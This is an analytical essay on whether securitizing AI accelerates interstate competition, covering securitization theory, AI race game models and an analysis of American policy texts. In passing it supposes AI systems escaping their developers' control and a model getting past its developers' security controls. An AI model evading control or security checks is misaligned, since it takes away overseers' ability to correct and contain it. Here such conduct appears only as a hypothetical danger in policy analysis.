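# Securitization of AI: does declaring an emergency speed up competition between states?

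## What does it mean to securitize an issue such as AI?

Securitization, a term from international relations, is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Terrorism was securitized in the United States after September 2001. Immigration has been securitized in several liberal democracies, where leaders have sent soldiers or tightened borders against people they describe as a danger to the nation. Most issues are never securitized. Road accidents, for example, kill many people every year, but governments handle them through speed limits, vehicle standards and debates over funding.

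Artificial intelligence (AI) could be securitized in the same way. Some officials say that a rival state could use it to gain a decisive advantage, and some researchers say that it could kill everyone. The researchers mostly hope for caution and agreements between governments, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) warn in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that states which treat AI as a matter of national security may put ever more resources into a development race, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. To find out whether declaring an emergency has these effects, we need to examine actual alarms, and that requires a fairly exact idea of what securitizing AI would involve.

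### How a claim becomes a security issue

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver who began to develop it in the late 1980s. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave it its fullest treatment in *Security* (1998). They built on an idea from the philosophy of language, that saying certain things is itself an act. For example, saying "I promise" makes a promise. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), treats "security" as a word of this kind. An official who applies it to a development claims a special right to use whatever means will block that development.

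Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a rival will soon have AI able to shut down the country's power grid, and asks for a secret development programme outside the ordinary budget. The minister is the securitizing actor, the person who presents the issue as a threat to survival. The threat is a rival with such AI. The referent object is whatever the minister says needs protection, in this case the state. The secrecy and off-budget money are exceptional measures, meaning steps outside normal political rules. Parliament is the audience, whose agreement the minister needs.

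So far the minister has only made a securitizing move. Buzan and colleagues write that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". If parliament ignores the claim, or tells the minister to wait for the next budget, the move has failed. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) lists the conditions that members of the school think make acceptance more likely: the form of the speech, the position of the speaker, and whether the threat has historical resonance.

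Securitization can fail dramatically, and Wæver's example is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the communist regimes had met demands for change by declaring that order was in danger, which rallied the party elite each time. In 1989 nobody wanted to make that declaration again, and the regimes collapsed from the inside.

It is less clear how much acceptance counts as success. According to *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), the 1998 book requires only that the argument resonate enough for a leader to be able to justify emergency measures. Other scholars require the measures themselves. Oels (2012) describes how, on the Copenhagen School's account, the securitization of climate change failed because researchers found no extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures that followed from it. The stricter standard seems to me worth keeping for AI, because speeches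 that compare AI to nuclear weapons are easy to make, while outsiders can check whether there has been a change in who decides and under what rules.

Calling an issue securitized means only that somebody has persuasively portrayed it as a threat, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress, and does not settle whether the threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but Saddam had none. A danger can also be grave even if nobody is convinced of it. Someone who says that the United States has securitized AI may therefore think that AI could end human life, or that the fear is nonsense. Wæver and Buzan (2020), defending themselves against critics in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, similarly argued that analysing a securitization does not imply agreeing with it.

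The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency handling and back into normal politics. Wæver's motto was "less security, more politics". The concern is that officials who invoke survival can cut debate short, sometimes for their own ends.

### Threat, risk and normal politics

Wæver saw early on that some dangers fit the theory badly. States built their security habits around contests of will, in which one government tries to impose itself on another. Pollution can be just as serious, but it has no will, so the language of defence suits it poorly. AI poses both kinds of danger. A hostile army that uses AI is engaged in a contest of wills, but an accident with a widely used model involves no such contest. A system that escapes its developers' control is hard to classify, because no government intends the escape, yet the people who fear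 it often describe the system as pursuing its own goals against human resistance.

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, addressed this problem for climate change and argued that talk of risk follows a different logic from talk of threats. In the political scientist Narottam Gaan's restatement, a threat directly causes harm, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible. A government can hope to defeat a threat but has to keep managing a risk, so long-term planning replaces emergency measures and security becomes one aim among several. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, applied a version of this distinction to Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted it for AI.

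| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to survival, usually from a named adversary | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that policy can adjust |
| What they ask for | Defence | Better management and more resilience | Trade-offs with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precaution, such as safety margins | Compromise |
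| AI example | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 | Secretary of State Blinken's remarks, 2024 |

The examples come from a set of twenty-five American texts in which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages by theme. In the interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for 10.67% of the labels and regulation for 3.34%. In Biden's order the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, much as makers of drugs and aircraft report to their regulators. In his remarks at an event on AI and sustainable development, Antony Blinken did not name an adversary, a danger or anything in need of protection. These percentages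 measure vocabulary, so they can be used to identify a securitizing move but not to determine whether Congress or anyone else accepted it.

Scholars disagree on whether risk framing is a kind of securitization. Corry treats them as separate, while Rhinard and colleagues write of "risk-oriented securitization" and found cases that governments had presented as business as usual. Corry's usage suits the question of AI competition better, because the claim at issue concerns emergencies, and a definition that included routine reporting duties would count nearly all AI policy as securitization. Still, some writers fear that risk framing makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical harms. Whether a policy requires securitization can also depend on how strict it is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count a duty to report as normal politics, but they think that a system in which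 government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above some level of capability would probably require securitization first.

### When humanity is the thing to protect

The minister in the example above spoke for a state, but a speaker can also claim to defend humanity. Macrosecuritization is securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, here usually humanity as a whole. If it succeeds, it can focus many national efforts on a single danger. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, explain why it had received little attention in securitization theory. States easily construct each other as threats, while a speaker who claims to defend humanity has trouble finding an audience because there is no world parliament to accept the claim.

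The best-known attempt to securitize AI is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat framing. They class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, as risk framing. Those statements also warn of catastrophe for humanity, but they call for research and an international governance regime without calling for emergency powers.

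Who or what is in danger is a separate question from how speakers describe the danger. Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann (2016), in *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, base their framework on this distinction, crossing three referent objects (territory, individuals, the planet) with a security and a risk dimension. People who argue about AI often confuse the two, assuming that anyone who mentions national security wants a race, or that anyone who speaks for humanity wants restraint. But Biden's order named national security among the things that AI put at risk and responded with regulation. Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied earlier dangers to all of humanity, blames great-power rivalry for the failure of most attempts to get states to act on humanity's behalf, but his claim is about what states tend to do and does not follow from the definitions.

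### Objections to the theory

The audience is the weakest part of the Copenhagen account. Securitization depends on the audience's consent, but the 1998 book barely explains who belongs to the audience or how an observer would recognise consent. Wæver has accepted that the term needs a better definition. When an American president calls AI a matter of survival, the listeners include voters, members of Congress, agency staff, company executives and scientists, who may well disagree with one another. Balzacq and colleagues suggest looking for the "enabling audience", those with the power to let the speaker act. They also distinguish moral support from a formal mandate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for him to go ahead.

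This answer works well where somebody holds a vote, but it helps less across borders. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025) discusses American officials' description of Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms, publics and governments would have to accept that claim, and many of them have commercial reasons to resist it. Max leaves the outcome open. China is a further difficulty because most studies of securitization concern democracies. Wæver's account of 1989 suggests that in a one-party state the audience that matters may be the ruling elite itself, though outsiders can seldom observe how that elite decides.

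McDonald also criticizes the school for focusing too much on leaders' speeches and the moment at which they speak. Images and the daily work of officials can also persuade people that something is a threat. Police forces, border guards and intelligence services turn issues into security matters through the databases they build and the cases they choose to link, often without any announcement. Some governments have used ordinary laws to set up waiting zones for migrants inside airports. AI could become a security matter in the same way, through export licences, procurement contracts and background checks on engineers.

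Balzacq and colleagues reply that the study of speech and the study of practice can work together, as they already do in many case studies. But combining them makes the concept somewhat less precise, because if ordinary laws can securitize an issue, exceptional measures no longer show when securitization has happened. A reasonable compromise for AI is to treat speeches as evidence that someone tried to securitize it, and changes in budgets, powers and routines as evidence that the attempt succeeded.

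Critics also question how much the theory explains. Stritzel (2007) finds tensions inside it, including one over the audience's role. If merely saying the word "security" is enough to securitize an issue, the audience's consent is superfluous, but if consent is essential, the word alone does much less than Wæver supposed. A contributor to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva objects that the theory describes a process and falls well short of a full causal account. Wæver himself later proposed, in *Politics, Security, Theory* (2011), to clarify what sort of theory it is and to specify where causal mechanisms belong in the analysis. The Copenhagen School can therefore help an observer recognise an emergency declaration about AI, but it doesn't show that such a declaration makes states compete faster, which needs separate evidence.

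### Danger signals and capability signals

Much of the evidence people cite for that further claim concerns a different kind of alarm. A danger signal is evidence or a warning that an AI system could cause serious harm, such as a test in which a model gives a novice usable help with making a pathogen. A capability signal is evidence that a rival can do something new, whether or not it is dangerous in itself.

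The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 was a capability signal. So was the January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American systems at a reportedly low cost. Sputnik also raised fears of attack, since a rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead. But Americans feared the rocket because the Soviets had it, so catching up was an obvious remedy, and nobody was warning that rockets might escape everyone's control. If a race followed either event, that is evidence of how governments react when a rival appears to pull ahead, but only partial evidence of how they would react to scientists who told them that AI is unsafe in anyone's hands.

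A single event can send both signals. A model that finds software flaws better than any human expert is a danger to every country's networks and an asset to the country that owns it. Governments may disagree about which fact matters more. If a government concludes that it must develop AI faster than a rival, it has received a race signal, whatever the people who published the finding intended.

### Three questions for each case

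The first question about any alarm is which institutions took over the issue. Budgets, licensing powers and the right to call meetings are better evidence of this than speeches, and they also reveal the quiet administrative changes that McDonald worries about. The kind of security institution matters too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note the growing involvement of the US Department of Homeland Security through its offices for cybersecurity and for countering weapons of mass destruction, whose job is largely to prevent harm. A military command with orders to field new systems would probably have different goals for AI.

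The next question is whether the measures sped up AI development or slowed it down, which their motive does not settle. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Such a programme would be meant to speed up development. But a government might also order AI companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that China could not copy them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that this rule, though motivated by rivalry, could limit the spread of dangerous systems and make runaway progress less likely. A measure's effect should be judged against what laboratories and ministries had already planned before the alarm. AI development was already moving fast, and growth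 that would have happened anyway is not evidence that the measure sped it up.

Finally, it matters how rivals respond, because one government's extra spending does not by itself speed up competition between states. Rivals may match the effort, ignore it or propose talks, and their response may take years to become visible, particularly where programmes are secret. The strongest evidence that emergency declarations speed up competition would be a case in which security institutions took charge after the alarm, development accelerated beyond earlier plans, and a rival accelerated in reply. A case in which security institutions took charge and development slowed would count against the claim.

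## Why can a warning of danger be heard as a reason to race?

Most evidence that an AI system is dangerous is also evidence that it is capable, because a system usually has to be powerful to be dangerous. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen must contain a lot of practical biological knowledge, which would be just as useful to a government that wanted vaccines or its own weapons. A model that gets past its developers' security controls has a skill that any intelligence agency would want. An official who reads about either result has good reason to ask what a rival could do with the same system.

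Physicists faced this problem before the atomic bomb existed. Leó Szilárd realised early that nuclear fission might make a weapon possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how Szilárd urged other physicists to keep their results secret and alerted policymakers to the danger. The best-known alert is the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt signed by Albert Einstein. It warned that a bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was interested, which gave Roosevelt a reason to support the research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

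A second warning came from inside the project in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely but kept worrying until the first test in July 1945. They tested the bomb anyway, partly because the United States had feared a German one. That fear can't be the whole explanation, because the programme began as a race with Germany but continued after Germany surrendered in May.

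How officials respond to a warning about AI depends partly on whether the danger comes from the system's power or from a fault in it. An AI adviser might misread intelligence data, wrongly predict an imminent attack and recommend striking first. No government would hurry to acquire a system with that fault, although it might hurry to build one without it. Loss of control is harder to classify. A system that nobody can control is useless to everyone, but a government may believe that its own engineers could control a system that a rival's could not.

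### The security dilemma

Even a government with no wish to dominate anyone can end up in a race because of the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so they respond in kind and all end up worse off. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) credits John Herz with coining the term in 1950 and Robert Jervis with applying the logic of the prisoner's dilemma to it in 1978. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the problem is worst when states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI is a clear example, since a model that finds software flaws can be used both to repair software and to attack it.

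Emergency measures can be misread in the same way. Suppose a government believes a danger signal and, to keep a dangerous system contained, puts its leading laboratories under the defence ministry and classifies their research. From abroad this would look much like the start of a crash programme. A rival could take it as a race signal even though nobody had decided to race, and the secrecy would make the mistake hard to correct.

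### A game with two states

A simple game shows when this kind of reasoning leads to a race. Two states choose at the same time whether to race, which means developing the most powerful AI they can as fast as they can, or to hold. A state gains V if it leads alone and loses L if it is left behind. A catastrophe would do damage D to each state, whoever caused it. Its probability is p1 if one state races and p2 if both do. Each state's payoffs are as follows.

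| | If the other state holds | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | V − p1·D | (V − L)/2 − p2·D |
| **Hold** | 0 | −L − p1·D |

When both states race, each has an even chance of leading, so its expected payoff includes half of V minus half of L. A state's best choice against each move by its rival is the one with the higher payoff in that column. If the rival holds back, racing is better when V > p1·D. If the rival races, racing is better when (V + L)/2 > (p2 − p1)·D. The second case uses only the difference between the probabilities because the rival has already created the danger p1, and holding back does not remove it.

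Let D be 100 throughout. In the baseline, V and L are both 4, p1 is 5% and p2 is 8%. A state that races alone gets 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by holding, so it has no reason to break a mutual pause. But if its rival races, the state gets −4 − 5 = −9 by holding and −8 by racing, so it should race too. Both holding and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone.

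The table shows what follows from three ways of interpreting a warning of danger. If both states hold, each gets 0, whatever the warning.

| How both states take the warning | V and L | p1, p2 | Racing alone | Holding while the other races | Both racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | 4 | 5%, 8% | −1 | −9 | −8 | Both hold, or both race |
| AI is more powerful than we thought | 12 | 5%, 8% | 7 | −17 | −8 | Both race |
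| AI is more dangerous to everyone | 4 | 15%, 25% | −11 | −19 | −25 | Both hold |
| Both of these | 12 | 15%, 25% | −3 | −27 | −25 | Both hold, or both race |

If officials notice only AI's power, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states race and end up at −8 when they could have had 0 by holding. If officials notice only the shared danger, holding is better whatever the rival does. Even if the rival races, a state does better being left behind, at −19, than joining the race, at −25.

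The last row is probably the most realistic, but it doesn't determine whether the states will race, because each should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding or racing. In the baseline, a state does better by racing if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. After the double warning, that threshold rises to 60%, so both states are slightly more reluctant to start. But if they do race, each loses 25 instead of 8.

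An emergency declaration could change the rival's choice because it gives the rival new evidence about what the speaker's government will do. This is true even though the declaration does not change D and the speaker may be sincere about p1 and p2. If the declaration raises the rival's estimate of the chance of a race from 55% to 65%, the rival's best choice changes from holding to racing. A declaration with visible limits on the government's own laboratories might lower the estimate instead.

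A government that ignores the danger can lead one that takes it seriously to race as well. If one government sees only the power, it will race regardless. The other will race too, even if it believes the whole warning, including the 15% and the 25%, because −25 is still better than −27.

### What the game leaves out

The numbers are invented, and different ones would give different results. With V at 12, a state prefers keeping a mutual pause to breaking it only if the danger from a single racer exceeds 12%, and nobody can measure that danger to within a few percentage points. The game also has each state choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Real governments choose again every year and see some of what the other is doing, which gives them chances to retaliate or rebuild trust.

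*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists similar gaps in its own model. The model gives each state only two options, so it rules out a middle course in which a state keeps developing AI but spends more on safety. More than two states may matter. And a country is not a single player, because an American administration that faces an election every four years may prefer a policy that helps it before the vote to one that serves the country over decades.

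V is also a crude summary. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that because AI is a general-purpose technology, competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, although it may include one in military uses. Much of what a state gains from AI in medicine or manufacturing takes nothing away from its rival. The game also leaves out war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Adding that risk to p2 would strengthen the case for holding if governments took it into account.

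### Does a shared danger hold states back?

The published models disagree about this, mostly because they start from different rows of the table. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a trust dilemma, in which both states would rather cooperate but each should defect if the other does. The baseline and double-warning rows have this structure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for catastrophe, so the risk of one deters neither state in the model. The paper gives a psychological reason for omitting it, which is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk while misaligned AI is a prospective one. If officials think this way, they will hear a warning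 with a double meaning first as news about the rival.

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND model two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

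The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and assess the risks the same way, and Abraham and colleagues want any agreement to be based on common knowledge of those risks. Common knowledge means that each government knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. A secret briefing to one president cannot produce it, even if the briefing is accurate and the president believes it. A public warning endorsed by scientists in both countries is more likely to. This is a particular problem for securitization because secrecy is one of the most common exceptional measures.

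Roussel and colleagues estimate how large the danger must be for states to pause. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A pausing state keeps developing, more slowly and with maximum safety, so it can still win. They measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that each will pause if its rival does once that multiple reaches about 1.6, and will pause even if its rival races once it reaches about 8.9. Between those figures, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. When one state is clearly ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that the symmetrical game above lacks.

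If the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, and the uncertainty parameter doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. This is a problem for people who want to warn governments by demonstrating the danger, because a striking test result may persuade officials that catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, which favours a pause, and also that the technology is within reach, which favours a race.

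Roussel and colleagues are nevertheless fairly hopeful. They argue that the perceived harm of losing control has grown since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the international network of AI safety institutes, and they conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people commonly assume. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.) But this conclusion assumes that the other variables stay fixed, and evidence of danger usually changes them too. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of the prize, so that measure falls when the prize looks larger.

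Tan (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two states competing to deploy AGI first. Let π be the probability that the system is safe and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys gets πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the state that waited gets −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term, −(1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state should therefore deploy whenever the prize V exceeds I/π, however large the loss D. The game above gives the same result against a racing rival if p1 equals p2, because a second racer then adds no danger.

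Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters short of existential catastrophe, will not slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, for example by making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, or by sharing the winner's gains. They may even speed it up. Suppose a government thinks its own system would be safe with probability 90% and its rival's with probability 80%. If D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 100, that belief adds 10 to the value of deploying first, and a larger D adds more. The governments that most fear catastrophe therefore have the strongest motive to hurry if they also distrust their rival's engineers.

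This is a serious argument, but it assumes that somebody is about to deploy. Tan compares only leading with following, which excludes the option in which both states wait and the technology becomes safer. He accepts this when he says that RAND's work covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race in which the rival's acceleration is the default. On this reading, a warning can restrain governments that have not yet committed to racing, but has much less effect on those that are sure the other side will not stop. Tan also observes that competition between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were raising the alarm. That fits his model, but it is equally consistent with the two governments ignoring the experts, or with rivalry driving the acceleration and the warnings only describing it.

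### What happens when states learn who is ahead

In the models that deal most directly with information, states know about the danger from the start, but they may or may not know how capable each of them is. These models therefore concern what a warning signals about capability.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest model, in which several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the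 teams, so at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own
- about 33% if each team knows only its own
- about 42% if every team knows everyone's

A team that does not know how its capabilities compare with its rivals' cannot tell whether cutting safety would win the race or endanger a win it would have had anyway, so it is cautious. Once capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead, and its safety level depends on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

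Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but it does not always apply. When enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. Less enmity reduces the risk in every case they consider.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues relax. In their model luck plays a part, and "decisiveness" measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. When capabilities are published, states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. The

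second effect dominates only when decisiveness is high. At lower levels, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War missile race as an example. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Perhaps, but the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after it had discovered the error, so the false alarm explains why the build-up began better than why it grew so large.

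South Africa assembled nuclear weapons in secret from 1979, and its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were, did not race to match it. Concealment can thus prevent a race as well as provoke one. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states seeking power have reason to hide even a proof of concept, since showing that something works may attract competitors.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests how a danger signal might raise decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and caution declined. The bomb had been dangerous all along, but officials now knew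 that effort would be rewarded. A safety test that shows exactly which methods give an AI system a dangerous ability could have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can also raise the risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two rival states that gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, either state can deploy the technology or wait until it knows more. A more powerful version makes both winning and disaster more likely, but a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. In the model, disaster is always worse than losing.

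In this setting, bad news about safety can lead states to hold back. In one example with fairly low enmity, where one state is ahead, both deploy the most powerful version they have as long as doing so carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above that level the laggard can hold back, and above about 20% the leader can too. Greater enmity raises these thresholds. The figures describe the safest stable outcome, and real rivals might settle on a worse one. Danger deters here because a state that waits may still win safely, whereas in Tan's model, if one side waits, the other deploys.

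By the same reasoning, reassuring states may raise the total chance of disaster. If researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, states that had been waiting may start to deploy it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they might deploy the system anyway, in which case making it safer reduces the danger.

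They also disagree with the earlier models about close races. When enmity is high, the most dangerous competitor may be a capable laggard, far enough behind to be desperate but near enough to win by taking risks. If it catches up, it can be more cautious. A laggard with no real chance usually gives up. A warning could therefore calm a distant rival and alarm a nearer one. Publishing how a dangerous system works may also turn a weak laggard into a capable one, which a warning alone would not do. Sharing can help if it is part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard, in return, agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

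## Who presents AI as a threat to one country, and who as a threat to everyone?

In the models above, officials behave differently depending on whether they see AI mainly as a prize or mainly as a shared danger, and their view depends partly on who speaks to them. In the United States, security bodies and many members of Congress warn about China, while scientists more often warn of a danger to humanity. But quite a few speakers give both warnings, and some change their message depending on the audience.

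### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The expert texts were statements and reports from scientific groups and think tanks, along with work by a few influential individuals. The press texts came from CNN and the *New York Times*.

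They labelled passages with thirty codes, some derived from securitization theory and some added after a first reading. "Security" was the most common, with 1,367 labels, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575 and "regulation" 457. Counts of pairs of codes that occurred together are more informative.

| | Occurrences with "catastrophic" | Occurrences with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|
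| **Control** | 41 | 13 |
| **Regulation** | 19 | 1 |
| **Militarization** | 0 | 18 |

People who wrote about catastrophe often went on to discuss control or regulation but never military uses, while those who wrote about an adversary hardly mentioned regulation.

Institutions differed in the same way. The National Security Commission on AI stressed militarization, while President Biden's order stressed regulation. The commission's 2019 report referred to China 696 times. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, had the highest share of militarization labels of all the documents, at 43.7%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think each institution's mandate explains much of this, because executive departments mostly treat AI as a risk to manage, while security and defence bodies are tasked with looking for opponents.

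The president may matter too, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this inconclusive, and I think they are right, because there are too few documents to separate a president's influence from an institution's. Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership has a section on protecting the American advantage, but his 2020 order on the government's own use of AI treats security more as a risk to manage.

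The choice of texts also limits the study. A government document had to discuss security, risks or threats to be included, so the high count for "security" was almost guaranteed and doesn't show how much official writing about AI is alarmed. The Congressional Research Service report, for example, is called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so it was likely to discuss the armed forces. Long documents also dominate the totals, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report whether a second reader would have applied the labels in the same way. The comparison between documents is still useful because it shows that official bodies in one country, writing about AI within four years of each other, asked for very different things.

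### Scientists and the "free world"

Most of the technical and scientific texts make humanity the referent object. The best known, the 2023 extinction statement, is an unusual securitizing move because it names what is in danger but not who should act or how. That probably made it easier to sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did. It also left governments free to choose the remedy, so one president could read it as an argument for a treaty and another as an argument for building a safer system before anyone else builds a dangerous one.

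The International Dialogues on AI Safety were more specific in their Beijing statement of March 2024. It warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", which is hardly milder than extinction, but a government that followed its advice on research and governance would have to work with its rivals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the extinction statement as threat framing and the Beijing statement as risk framing, yet the extinction statement uses "risk" twice and names no adversary. The main difference seems to be that only the Beijing statement recommends how to respond.

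Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are also rather generous in deciding who presents AI as a threat to humanity. They include press articles that reject talk of extinction, reasoning that these articles still describe global risks. But one passage they quote is only a request that the public and policymakers address "real risks" and "not fictional ones", which does not identify humanity as what needs protection. Their finding is strongest for organised statements by scientists.

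Technical experts do not always present AI as a threat to everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in 2024. He expects superintelligence and takes its dangers seriously, but concludes that the United States must build it first. He wants to protect the "free world", represented by the United States, from China. He worries most that China or another adversary will steal the weights of an AI system that can do AI research, just as progress is about to speed up sharply.

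Aschenbrenner's essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" 6 times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe an "existential race" with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. These counts show what he dwells on, but much less about his reasoning. He believes that a comfortable American lead would give the US time to make superintelligence safe, so in his view winning the race protects everyone, and he could have argued this without using the word "humanity". His treatment of the alternatives to racing is better evidence of where he stands, since he dismisses a pause in AI development as "clearly not the way" with little argument. The counts also don't show whether anyone in government agreed with him.

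Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its Manhattan Project for AI. The timing doesn't show that the essay influenced the commission. But the recommendation is a very clear securitizing move, because the commission was asking for a crash programme to keep the country ahead of a rival, and the original Manhattan Project was secret and run by the army. Congress would still have had to provide money or new powers for the move to count as a success.

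### Congress

American politicians were describing AI as a contest with China well before the extinction statement. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz opened a 2016 hearing by warning that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and others could have "grave implications for national security". Warnings that AI might kill everyone may have strengthened this way of talking, but they cannot have started it in Congress if it was already there seven years earlier.

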